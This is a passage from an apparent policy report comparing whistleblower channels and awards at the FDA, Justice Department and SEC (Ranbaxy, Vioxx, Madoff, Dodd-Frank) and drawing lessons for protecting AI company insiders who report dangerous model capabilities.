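After Thakur first contacted the FDA, the agency approved 11 of the 30 products later covered by the 2008 restrictions. Rivera-Martinez told him in 2006 that the agency was under heavy pressure to approve another Ranbaxy drug as soon as a patent expired. The FDA says that it acted appropriately on the evidence it had and that it must judge each factory separately. Ranbaxy made its generic Lipitor at an American plant that was not under investigation. But the company had originally applied to make it at an Indian plant that the FDA later blacklisted, and the agency let it switch.

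Thakur had no lawyer until 2007, when he found an organisation that helps whistleblowers get one. He then filed a sealed complaint under the False Claims Act. Prosecutors charged no executives, but in May 2013 Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts and agreed to pay $500 million. Business Standard reported that $350 million of this settled civil claims, including claims that government health programmes had paid for substandard drugs between 2003 and 2010, and that Thakur's share was $48.6 million.

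### What 26 whistleblowers said

Thakur received far more money than most successful whistleblowers. Kesselheim and his co-authors studied what the process was like for the people who started it. They identified 42 whistleblowers in 17 federal cases against drug manufacturers that were settled between January 2001 and March 2009, and interviewed 26 of them, typically for about 40 minutes. Twenty-two of the 26 had worked for the company they reported.

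Eighteen of the 22 employees had first tried to fix the problem internally. Twelve said that managers dismissed their complaints and told them to follow orders. Only six of the 26 had set out to bring a False Claims Act case. The others brought one after talking to lawyers they had hired for something else, such as an employment dispute, or because family or friends encouraged them.

None of the 26 said that money had motivated them. Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm, finds this hard to accept and points to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from settlements with drug makers in a single month. But Ven-a-Care was an outside business, so its motives are weak evidence of employees' motives. The researchers admit that people may prefer to describe their reasons flatteringly. The small number who planned to sue is better evidence that money wasn't the motive, because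 it depends less on how people describe their own character.

The cases lasted an average of 4.9 years. Most of the whistleblowers helped gather evidence, for example by recording conversations with colleagues or copying files. Ten described conflict with the investigators, and several complained that the government told them nothing about the progress of their cases. The NRC's rule of writing to an insider at least every 180 days would have helped keep them informed.

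Most of the employees suffered serious harm because they reported. Eighteen of the 22 employees said the company had put pressure on them, and at least eight described devastating financial losses. Only two still worked in the drug industry after the settlement. The awards, after tax and legal fees, ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, and a majority thought this was small for the time and damage involved. Still, 22 of the 26 felt that what they had done was important.

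The study included only insiders who had won their cases, and those whose cases failed probably had a worse time. It also shows how retaliation can get around the law. Some companies changed an employee's sales territory so that the person would miss targets and could be dismissed for it. The court's seal did not hide the identity of employees who had already complained to their managers, because the company could easily guess who had sued.

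### When a danger has to become a bill

A False Claims Act case needs a loss to the government, so an insider who thinks a drug is dangerous has to show that the government should not have paid for it. The 17 cases in the study reflect this. Eight mainly concerned prices and rebates, eight concerned marketing for uses the FDA had not approved, and one involved kickbacks and falsified tests that made patients look eligible for a drug. None centred on a badly run factory, so the Ranbaxy case was unusual. Even after it settled, Skadden's *Takeaways from Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013) identified significant questions about whether manufacturing violations could support this kind of claim.

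Still, many of these billing cases were also about safety. In four of the eight marketing cases, the allegations included false, missing or suppressed information about a drug's safety. Seven of the people interviewed said they had acted to protect the public, and one had collected autopsy reports. More recently, Health Capital Consultants' *DOJ Reports Record $6.8 Billion in False Claims Act Recoveries* describes prescription drug cases over opioid dispensing as well as pricing. A law about government money can therefore be used against a dangerous practice if the government is paying for it.

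The reward also did not divert Thakur from the safety regulator, since he had gone to the FDA almost two years before he learned that he could sue. The lawsuit brought a large penalty and paid Thakur, but it did little to get bad drugs off the shelves, because the FDA had imposed its main restrictions by 2009, four years before the settlement. The lawsuit also kept his detailed allegations from the public, because the complaint was sealed from 2007 until 2013.

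The evaluator with the bioweapons result would have trouble using the False Claims Act. In version A, she might have a case if the company had used its false safety statement to sell the model to a federal agency. In version B, where the company has said nothing, she would probably have no case. As with securities awards, any payment would depend on the money recovered, not on how dangerous the model was.

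Britain has no equivalent of these lawsuits. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency approves medicines, inspects manufacturers and collects reports of side effects through its Yellow Card scheme. British whistleblowing law can protect a worker who reports a danger to someone's health even if the employer has broken no law, so the insider does not have to present the danger as a financial claim. But British regulators were among those who did not answer Thakur's first email. Like the FDA, the British agency has to judge evidence against medicines it has approved.

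### Vioxx

David Graham's case shows how difficult that can be, even for a scientist inside the regulator. The FDA approved Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. The next year a Merck trial called VIGOR found that heart attacks were five times as common among patients on a high dose as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA received the results in June 2000 but did not change the label until April 2002.

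Graham was associate director for science in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety. He worked with Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, to measure the risk in ordinary patients. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the study examined the records of 1.39 million people, including 26,748 who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took its main competitor, Celebrex. Compared with Celebrex, a high dose of Vioxx multiplied the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death by 3.7, and a low dose by 1.5.

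In August 2004 Graham prepared a conference poster which concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. Graham (2004) says in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that managers pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him from presenting them. The head of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, suggested a change because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. Graham presented the poster anyway. At a meeting on 22 September, a senior manager in his own office called the study "a scientific rumor".

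Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later because of new results from its own trial, not because of Graham's warning. The trial compared a normal dose with a placebo and found more heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx after 18 months.

Graham feared for his job and had gone to the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that protects whistleblowers. In California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, the group's legal director, Tom Devine, says that FDA managers called him anonymously and accused Graham of bullying and possible scientific misconduct. He says they could not support these accusations. The FDA acknowledged that an employee had contacted the group but denied any earlier knowledge of the calls.

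On 18 November Graham testified before the Senate Finance Committee. As a federal employee, he was legally protected when he told Congress about a danger, but a Merck employee would not have been. He estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He got that range by applying the risks in Merck's trials to the whole country, while his report on the Kaiser study had put the figure at nearly 28,000.

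### Judging one's own approvals

Graham blamed the way the FDA had divided its work. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, so any serious new danger suggested that the office had made a mistake. His own office could study the danger but had no power to act on it.

Graham also objected to the FDA's standard of proof. The FDA generally wanted 95% certainty that a drug worked before approving it, which protected patients from useless medicines. But it then wanted the same certainty that an approved drug was harmful, so doubt favored the drug. Graham told the senators that the FDA had approved Serevent, an asthma medicine, despite a large British study that pointed to extra deaths with 90% certainty. Treating statistical significance as certainty is loose, but his point about the burden of proof is sound. An AI evaluator with a handful of alarming transcripts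 would struggle to meet such a standard.

The FDA's account was different. In the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), Sandra Kweder of the Office of New Drugs says the agency took the VIGOR results to outside experts and then looked for the same danger at lower doses. Two trials in elderly patients showed no sign of it, and a three-month trial with 6,000 patients produced very few heart problems. The Kaiser study itself came out of the agency's efforts to settle the question. Kweder considered Merck's final trial much stronger evidence because it compared Vioxx with a placebo.

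Kweder's account makes the FDA's doubts about the low dose reasonable. It explains less well why managers wanted Graham to soften his conclusion about the high dose, since the VIGOR results had already supported that conclusion four years earlier.

The Ranbaxy case offers some further support for Graham's view. FDA inspectors took Thakur's evidence seriously, while other parts of the agency kept approving the company's drugs. According to David Nelson, a congressional investigator, all eight inspectors his team asked said they would never take a Ranbaxy drug. But reluctance to question past approvals was probably only part of the problem, because patent deadlines, the need to prove fraud and the long notice given before foreign inspections also slowed the agency down.

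The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, suggested an independent drug safety office. The FDA instead promised an outside review and a formal process for scientific disagreements. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, but it left the safety and approval offices in the same centre. An independent office would have spared Graham from managers who wanted to please the people who had approved Vioxx. But without powers of its own, it would still have had to persuade those people to act. If a government body had cleared the evaluator's model for release, she would need a recipient that could overrule that body.

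## What has the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme achieved?

In May 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, received a correct and detailed explanation of why Bernard Madoff's investment business was probably a fraud. The warning was as good as any the FDA received, but the SEC ignored it and hadn't caught Madoff when he confessed in December 2008. In 2010, after that scandal and the wider financial crisis, Congress created a programme that pays people who report securities violations a share of the money the SEC collects. The SEC has since awarded well over $2 billion.

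### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran a well-known stock-trading firm in New York and a much more secretive business that invested other people's money. The second was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays existing investors with money from new ones.

Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston, worked this out as an outside competitor without access to Madoff's books. Madoff claimed to buy shares of large companies and limit his losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. Markopolos argued that this strategy could not produce such steady returns, and that Madoff could not have traded as many options as he claimed.

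Markopolos sent the SEC versions of this argument in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005, the last of which listed about 30 warning signs. In a passage quoted by the blogger Skinner (2008), he told the SEC that it owed him no reward and that he was reporting Madoff because it was the right thing to do. By December 2005 he had begun to doubt the SEC's New York office and contacted the Wall Street Journal.

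The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, later investigated how the agency had handled the case. He told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). It had conducted three examinations and two investigations but had never confirmed with an independent party that his trades took place. Kotz's outside experts considered such confirmation the most important step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme.

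SEC staff came close to checking Madoff's trades with a third party several times. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of share trades, but they got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. Another official wrote to a financial institution through which Madoff said he cleared trades. It replied that his account had no activity for the period in question, but the official neither followed up nor told the examiners.

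Two teams from different offices examined Madoff at the same time in 2004 and 2005. Neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them.

The investigation that followed Markopolos's third letter was no better. The staff were fairly inexperienced, doubted him almost immediately and turned down his offers of more evidence. They spent most of their time on side issues, such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They asked the industry body whether Madoff held any options on a certain date, and took no further steps when it reported that he held none.

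Kotz found no evidence of corruption or of interference by senior officials. Private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. The SEC's examinations helped Madoff, because he told hesitant investors that the agency had looked into his business. If a government body tested an AI model and missed a danger, the developer could use the test to reassure people in the same way.

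A cash award would not have changed the outcome, since Markopolos kept writing without one. The SEC lacked people who could follow his argument and who would check it with someone other than the suspect. The changes Kotz was considering included requirements that someone experienced in the subject review a tip before the SEC dropped it, that staff interview people who made credible complaints in depth, and that staff record who had decided not to act and why. These rules would suit a recipient of AI disclosures, which should also test the model itself when it can, not just ask the company for its results.

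### From the old bounty to the Dodd-Frank programme

The SEC already had a reward scheme when Markopolos wrote, but it covered only insider trading and paid no more than 10% of the penalty. According to Compliance Week, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the SEC's Bounty Program* (2010) found that the SEC had paid a total of $159,537 to five people under the scheme since 1989. About 30 applications from the scheme's last five years had received no formal decision, and few people inside or outside the agency knew that the scheme existed.

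The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 replaced it with a much larger programme. The Act created an Office of the Whistleblower and made awards mandatory for anyone who meets the conditions. The person must volunteer information that comes from their own knowledge or analysis and that the SEC did not already have. The information must lead to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects, including the first $1 million. Successful cases that other authorities bring using the same information can increase the award.

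An insider who files anonymously through a lawyer must tell the SEC who they are before receiving an award. The rules also cover outsiders who contribute original analysis, so Markopolos would qualify.

The law normally bars compliance officers and internal auditors from claiming awards, because finding misconduct is their job and an award could give them a reason to hold back what they find and report it to the government for money. One exception covers those who told their superiors at least 120 days before reporting to the government. An award scheme for AI would need to decide whether safety evaluators can claim awards, since they are paid to look for dangers and are also the people most likely to find them.

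The SEC pays awards from its Investor Protection Fund, which it fills entirely with monetary sanctions from people who broke securities law. Awards therefore don't reduce what the victims of the fraud get back, and Congress doesn't have to approve the money each year. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the fund held about $319 million at the end of that year.

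### One award in numbers

Suppose an accountant reports that her employer has invented some of its revenue. The SEC wins the case and a court orders the company to pay $20 million, but the SEC can collect only $12 million.

Her award must be between 10 and 30% of the $12 million, which is $1.2 million to $3.6 million. Since 2020 the SEC has presumed that an insider should get the full 30% if that comes to no more than $5 million and the insider has done nothing wrong, so she would probably receive $3.6 million. Lawyers typically charge 30 to 40% of the award plus costs. At 40%, hers would take $1.44 million and leave her with $2.16 million before costs and tax.

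If she had waited too long to report or had taken part in the fraud, the presumption would not apply and the SEC could choose a lower percentage. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct. It also considers how significant the information was, how much the insider helped and whether she used her employer's internal reporting system.

Whether the whistleblower is paid can depend more on small differences in the case than on anything she does. She would get nothing if the court had ordered $900,000, or if the company had no money left. In September 2025 the SEC approved an award for someone who had explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing.

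### Tips, awards and sanctions

The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. Its annual figures, with tips rounded, are as follows.

| Fiscal year | Tips | People who received awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,200 | 8 | $60 million |
| 2020 | 6,900 | 39 | $175 million |
| 2021 | 12,200 | 108 | $564 million |
| 2022 | 12,300 | 103 | $229 million |
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | nearly $600 million |
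| 2024 | 25,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million |

A few very large awards explain much of the variation. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex* describes the largest, $279 million for a whistleblower in a case against Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company. That was almost half of the total for 2023. The following year, two people shared about $98 million, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

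The number of tips is an even less reliable measure of how many people report. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Without them, the total rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to about 15,000, while the published total rose by only 8%. The SEC can bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025, but it can't use that power against someone just for sending many tips. An institution that accepts reports about AI online should expect a few people to send thousands, especially now that software can write them.

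The annual report for 2025 does not give the share of tips that lead to a case. Dividing the 48 people who received awards by that year's tips gives about 0.2%, or 0.3% excluding tips from the two bulk senders. This understates the programme's success, because each year's awards are for tips made several years earlier, when fewer people were reporting. Dividing by the 5,200 tips of 2019 would still give under 1%. Some of the other tips will have helped the SEC in cases that were too small to qualify for an award, or that it lost.

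Most people who apply for an award do not get one. In 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people, almost six times the number it rewarded. Often the investigators had never received the applicant's information, or had not used it.

Even successful applicants wait a long time. The SEC must first investigate and win. It then posts a notice of the case, and the insider has 90 days to apply. Staff make a preliminary decision, which the insider can dispute, before the commissioners issue a final order. The rules set no deadline for the whole process, and the latest report gives no average time, but there is some indication of the delay in the fund's accounts. The SEC paid out $170 million in 2025 but awarded only about $60 million, so most of the money went on awards from earlier years.

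The amount the programme has recovered for the public is harder to measure. The SEC told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter that it had awarded more than $1.9 billion to 397 people by the end of fiscal year 2023. No award can exceed 30% of the money collected, so the authorities must have collected at least $6.3 billion in those cases. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, credits the programme with more than $6 billion in sanctions and calls it a resounding success. But the SEC might have discovered some of these violations anyway, and some insiders came forward after an investigation had already opened.

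### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The SEC's headcount fell by 17% in fiscal year 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026), a post by a law firm that represents employees. The agency also merged offices and disbanded some enforcement units. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports that the SEC brought 22% fewer enforcement actions the following year. The SEC (2026) gives that year's total as 348 actions and $1.095 billion in monetary relief. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, says that such numbers are not the most telling measure of success and that the agency should focus on its mission to protect investors.

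Awards fell and then partly recovered. The total for 2025 was the lowest since 2017, and the SEC denied all 24 claims that it decided in the next three months (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). Advocates warned that people would stop coming forward. But the SEC ended fiscal year 2026 with 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The average award was about $2.4 million, compared with $1.3 million in 2025 and $5.4 million in 2024. Smoak's law firm, which represents whistleblowers, believes the agency strongly supports the programme but still thinks it has become stingier.

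A few people again received most of the money. When awards for 2026 had reached $88 million, Whistleblower Network News calculated that three people had received almost 90% of the money and 14 others had received less than $500,000 each.

The drop in enforcement will probably reduce awards for years, because the SEC calculates them as a percentage of the sanctions collected. Even if insiders had prompted every case in 2026 and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at the maximum rate of 30% would total about $330 million. Matching the 2023 total would require several large sanctions from earlier years or from other authorities. Someone who reports a fraud now may get a smaller award, or none, because the agency's priorities later change for reasons the insider cannot control.

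### Do awards produce better reports?

The contrast with the old scheme suggests that awards matter. The SEC paid five people in 20 years when awards were small and little known, and 397 in the first 13 years of the new programme. But Congress changed several other things at the same time, including the range of violations covered, the protection against retaliation and the publicity, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase was due to the money.

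Research on other industries offers better evidence. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large US corporate frauds came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often gives insiders a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large. Awards could contribute to it even if money did not motivate the drug industry whistleblowers, as they said, because an award can also make a lawyer willing to take the case and make the loss of a career more bearable.

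More reports are useful only if someone can sort them. The SEC received nearly 50 tips every working day in 2021 and had a few dozen people to sift them, according to KU Law's *Study shows whistleblower programs marred by cronyism, mismanagement, secrecy* (2022). Alexander Platt, the law professor whose study it describes, argues that private lawyers now do much of the sorting. He used freedom of information requests to get data on every award recipient up to 2020 from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which runs a similar programme for derivatives markets.

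In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Platt reports that both the SEC and the CFTC made twice as many awards to people with lawyers as to people without. Those with lawyers received five times as much money in total from the SEC and 28 times as much from the CFTC. Clients of lawyers who had won before got much larger awards than clients of newcomers. One firm's clients received a fifth of all the money the SEC paid, and about a quarter went to clients of lawyers who used to work at the SEC.

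Platt thinks this is costly and unfair. He estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries had taken up to $300 million by 2020, enough for the SEC to roughly quadruple its sorting staff if Congress had given it the money directly. Former officials have said they keep in close touch with the investigators on their clients' cases. Platt also worries that someone with good information may stay silent after working out how much of the award the lawyers would take.

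Defenders of the lawyers usually argue that they improve the tips. A lawyer who is paid only if the case succeeds has a strong reason to turn away weak tips and present the others clearly. This could explain much of what Platt found, because experienced lawyers can choose the best clients. His data cover only people who won, so they cannot show whether the SEC treats two equally good tips differently. One reader of his post also doubted that legal fees deter many people, arguing that most insiders care more about whether the regulator will act.

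Both sides may be right, since the SEC can depend too much on lawyers to sort tips even if they are good at it. An official with dozens of tips to read that day has reason to start with the ones from familiar law firms. Markopolos had no such firm to vouch for him, and a person without a lawyer might have the best evidence the agency receives all year.

Private sorting has another drawback for reports about dangerous AI capabilities, because the lawyer would have to judge whether a model's answers would really help someone make a weapon, which few lawyers can do. The lawyer's office would also hold copies of those answers. A recipient of AI disclosures would do better to have its own technical staff sort the reports, and to let lawyers file a short description first and send the hazardous material later by a secure route.

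### Rule 21F-17 and agreements that impede reporting

The programme is also meant to stop companies from silencing insiders. SEC Rule 21F-17, which took effect in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC first used the rule against a company's agreements in 2015. KBR, an engineering contractor, had required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement that they could be disciplined, or even dismissed, if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from speaking to it, but it considered the wording itself unlawful. KBR paid $130,000 and changed the statement. An agency could rarely prove such a case if it had to find someone who had stayed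 silent.

The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. The employees could still report to the SEC, but the agreements removed a financial incentive to do so.

The penalties are small for a large company, but changing a standard contract affects every employee who signs it. OpenAI's exit agreements, which insiders asked the SEC to investigate in a July 2024 complaint, show why this matters in AI. But Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations. If the company had misled no investor, the rule would not invalidate an agreement that stopped the evaluator from telling a government laboratory about her bioweapons result.

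### Digital Realty v. Somers

Dodd-Frank gives insiders who qualify strong protection against retaliation. They have up to six years to sue their employer directly in federal court and can recover double their lost pay. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives employees of listed companies 180 days to complain to OSHA and provides only ordinary back pay.

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said it fired him soon after he told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had not told the SEC. When he sued under Dodd-Frank, the company argued that he was not a whistleblower, because the act defines one as a person who gives information to the SEC.

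In February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the company. The SEC had interpreted the act to cover internal reports too, but the justices held that the definition was clear. Somers might have had a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, but he did not file one in time.

The ruling gives insiders conflicting incentives. The SEC may increase an award for someone who first used the company's reporting system. It also treats a tip as made on the date of the internal report if the insider goes to the agency within 120 days. But insiders whose employer fires them between the two reports lose the stronger protection. A careful lawyer will therefore advise a client to write to the SEC before telling a manager, or on the same day. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling was probably one reason for that year's record number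 of tips. Grassley has proposed extending the protection to people who report only to their employer.

This would be a serious flaw in a law for AI, where half of insiders may first report internally and the right outside recipient is often unclear. The evaluator told her managers about her result first. Under a statute written like Dodd-Frank, the company could fire her for that and she would have no claim. She would also have no claim if she reported in good faith to an agency other than the one named in the definition. A legislature can avoid both problems by protecting internal reports and reports to any public body that could reasonably be responsible.

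### Awards when there is no fine

The SEC awards whistleblowers a share of the sanctions, so under its formula someone who reported a dangerous model would receive nothing if the company had broken no law. This would be true even of the most useful reports, those made early enough that they may prevent harm.

The fund offers a partial solution. The fine in a case determines the size of the SEC's award, but the money comes from the fund rather than directly from the fine. A legislature could create a similar fund, finance it with a levy on frontier developers and set award amounts another way. Several factors the SEC already weighs are not financial, such as the importance of the information, the insider's help and how promptly they reported.

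For example, a fund of $20 million could pay $500,000 for a report that independent testers confirm and up to $5 million for one that leads a company to withdraw or change a dangerous model. That would cover between four and 40 awards. The fund could also pay within months because it would not have to wait for a court case. Delays like the SEC's would matter more to an evaluator who has lost her job than they do to an insider in finance, because the insider can at least estimate how much money a fraud involves, while nobody can put a dollar figure on the danger the evaluator reported.

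Fixed awards would require someone to decide how dangerous a model was, and the company would often dispute the decision. Insiders might exaggerate, or wait for a minor problem to become a major one, so the scheme would need a penalty for delay like the SEC's. The awards might also be too small to matter to employees whose shares are worth many millions. Protecting their vested equity could be worth more to them than any payment the government is likely to offer.

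Besides encouraging people to report, awards give them access to lawyers, who take SEC cases without charging in advance because they expect a share of the award. Without awards, an insider at an AI company would have to pay for advice or find a charity to provide it, and anonymous reporting through a lawyer would mainly help those who could afford one. A small public budget for independent legal advice would solve this at a lower cost than multimillion-dollar awards. The ban on impeding reports would cost even less, because it requires only an agency that reads the contracts and can penalise companies whose contracts break the ban, with no need for a fund or proof that a model is dangerous.

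## What makes insiders report, and what makes a recipient act?

Awards, legal advice and a ban on gagging contracts help encourage insiders to report, but they do not make anyone act on the reports. Studies of insiders help explain why people report, while the records of the nuclear, drug and financial authorities are a better guide to what happens after a report is made.

### Four recipients side by side

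The drug industry needs two columns, because the FDA and the Justice Department receive different kinds of report.

| | NRC | FDA | Justice Department | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Licenses, inspects and fines | Approves drugs, inspects factories, restricts imports | Sues for three times the government's loss | Demands documents and seeks fines |
| Expertise | Engineers, including resident inspectors | Scientists and factory inspectors | Lawyers and investigators | Lawyers and financial examiners |
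| Confidentiality | Only staff who need the name get it, with exceptions | Thakur first wrote under a false name | Court seals the complaint during the investigation | Insider can file anonymously through a lawyer |
| Awards | None | None | 15–30% of the money recovered | 10–30% of the money collected |
| Reports in a year | 261 allegations (2024) | More than 900 clinical trial referrals (2023) | 1,297 whistleblower suits (2025) | About 27,000 tips (2025) |
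| Share acted on | 18% of reactor concerns and 39% of materials concerns confirmed | About one inspection for every nine referrals | No comparable figure, since insiders can sue alone | Under 1% of tips lead to an award |
| Main failure | Tolerated the refuelling practice at Millstone | Kept approving Ranbaxy's drugs; resisted its own scientist on Vioxx | Took six years to settle the Ranbaxy case | Never verified Madoff's trades |

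The NRC, FDA and SEC figures measure different things, so they don't establish that the NRC acts on a far larger share of its reports than the SEC. The NRC's percentages are the share of concerns that its staff found to be true, and one allegation can contain several concerns. The FDA counts inspections, whatever the inspectors found. The SEC figure covers only people who received awards.

If a worker correctly reports a minor fault and the company fixes it without a penalty, the NRC would record a confirmed concern and the FDA might record an inspection. At the SEC, the same report would be one of the thousands of tips that earned no award.

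The yearly totals are no easier to compare. The SEC's total includes thousands of tips from two people, whereas every False Claims Act suit must be filed in federal court. The FDA's referrals include reports that companies had to make. A fair comparison would require each authority to publish how many insider reports it received and how many led it to demand a change. An institution for AI disclosures could publish both figures from its first year.

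### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker took a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Each case typically took 90 minutes to three hours to research, mainly from interviews and press reports. Where the evidence was incomplete, the paper gives a range. The lower figure includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure adds all the unclear ones.

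The typical whistleblower in the sample was a well-educated employee in their forties at an organisation with more than 10,000 staff. At least two thirds first reported within a year of discovering the problem, and at least 77% were still in the job when they reported. Moral reasons played a part in at least 87% of cases, although at least a third of the whistleblowers also held a grudge.

Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported internally, but other evidence suggests the usual share is higher. Most of the drug company employees whom Kesselheim and his co-authors interviewed had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 campaign post by AIWI, cites SEC data showing that three quarters of award recipients did the same, though the SEC's rules encourage this. Government bodies account for 43% of Beri and Baker's sample, and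 people there may behave differently. At an AI company, where researchers routinely discuss problems with colleagues, the share who start internally could well be above half.

Between 57 and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. Four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57% but helped those of 17 to 30%.

The paper also records what might have discouraged these people from reporting:

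| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Of the 17 people for whom there is a clear answer, 12 (about 70%) doubted that anyone would act. Almost the same proportion, 13 of 18, feared retaliation. Ganz and Koch call the expectation of inaction the primary deterrent to whistleblowing but give no data for this. The 30 cases suggest that it is about as common as the fear of retaliation or of losing friends and standing.

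All of these people overcame their doubts and reported, so the sample cannot show how many others stayed silent or which deterrent stopped them. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by looking at colleagues who knew of the problem and said nothing, but found too little information to publish.

The sample also leaves out failed reports, because the lists contain people whose reports eventually had an effect. Famous cases are less likely to involve someone who stayed anonymous, and 73% of these cases took place in the United States. With only 30 cases, a result of 50% is statistically compatible with a true rate between about a third and two thirds, even as an estimate for the two lists alone.

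### What AI company staff know and trust

No published survey appears to have asked the staff of frontier developers whether they know of an outside channel and would trust it. AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up, but AIWI does not appear to have released any results. Any results will have limitations, because the respondents are volunteers who can skip any question. To protect their anonymity, AIWI checks only indirectly that they work at these companies, partly through questions that an outsider would struggle to answer.

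*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a concern in internal meetings because raising it felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted by the industry (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%). But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% would include someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass. "AI workers" may also be a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers. The survey is therefore weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, and it does not show whether these people would have told a regulator.

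AIWI's interviews are more relevant, although its campaign post does not say how many people it spoke to. Many of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Indirect retaliation is especially hard to prove.

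The companies' written policies offer limited reassurance. When AIWI launched its campaign in 2025, only OpenAI, of six companies, had published its whistleblowing policy. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's internal reports go through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), companies answer questions about their own whistleblowing systems, including whether they cover violations of the company's safety framework. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* includes another 16 questions on the subject. These answers can show what a policy promises, but finding out whether employees believe it would require asking them.

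Some safety staff also stay quiet to keep their influence. In 2024 TIME described people at AI companies who expected that going public would end their chance to affect important decisions. A confidential recipient could let them report without losing that chance. But contact with outsiders is itself risky. Koch and his co-authors write that Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers fired by OpenAI, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes that account, but a colleague with a worrying test result may now hesitate to contact anyone outside the company.

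### What brings reports in

Protection matters to staff at frontier developers because they have a lot to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that salary would lose roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone. Foreign employees may also lose their right to stay in the country.

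The sectors offer only indirect evidence that protection increases reporting. The best example is that the SEC received a record number of tips in the year insiders learned from *Digital Realty v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act would not protect purely internal reports. This suggests that protection affects where people report, which is a strong argument for protecting reports to the recipient that can do the most good.

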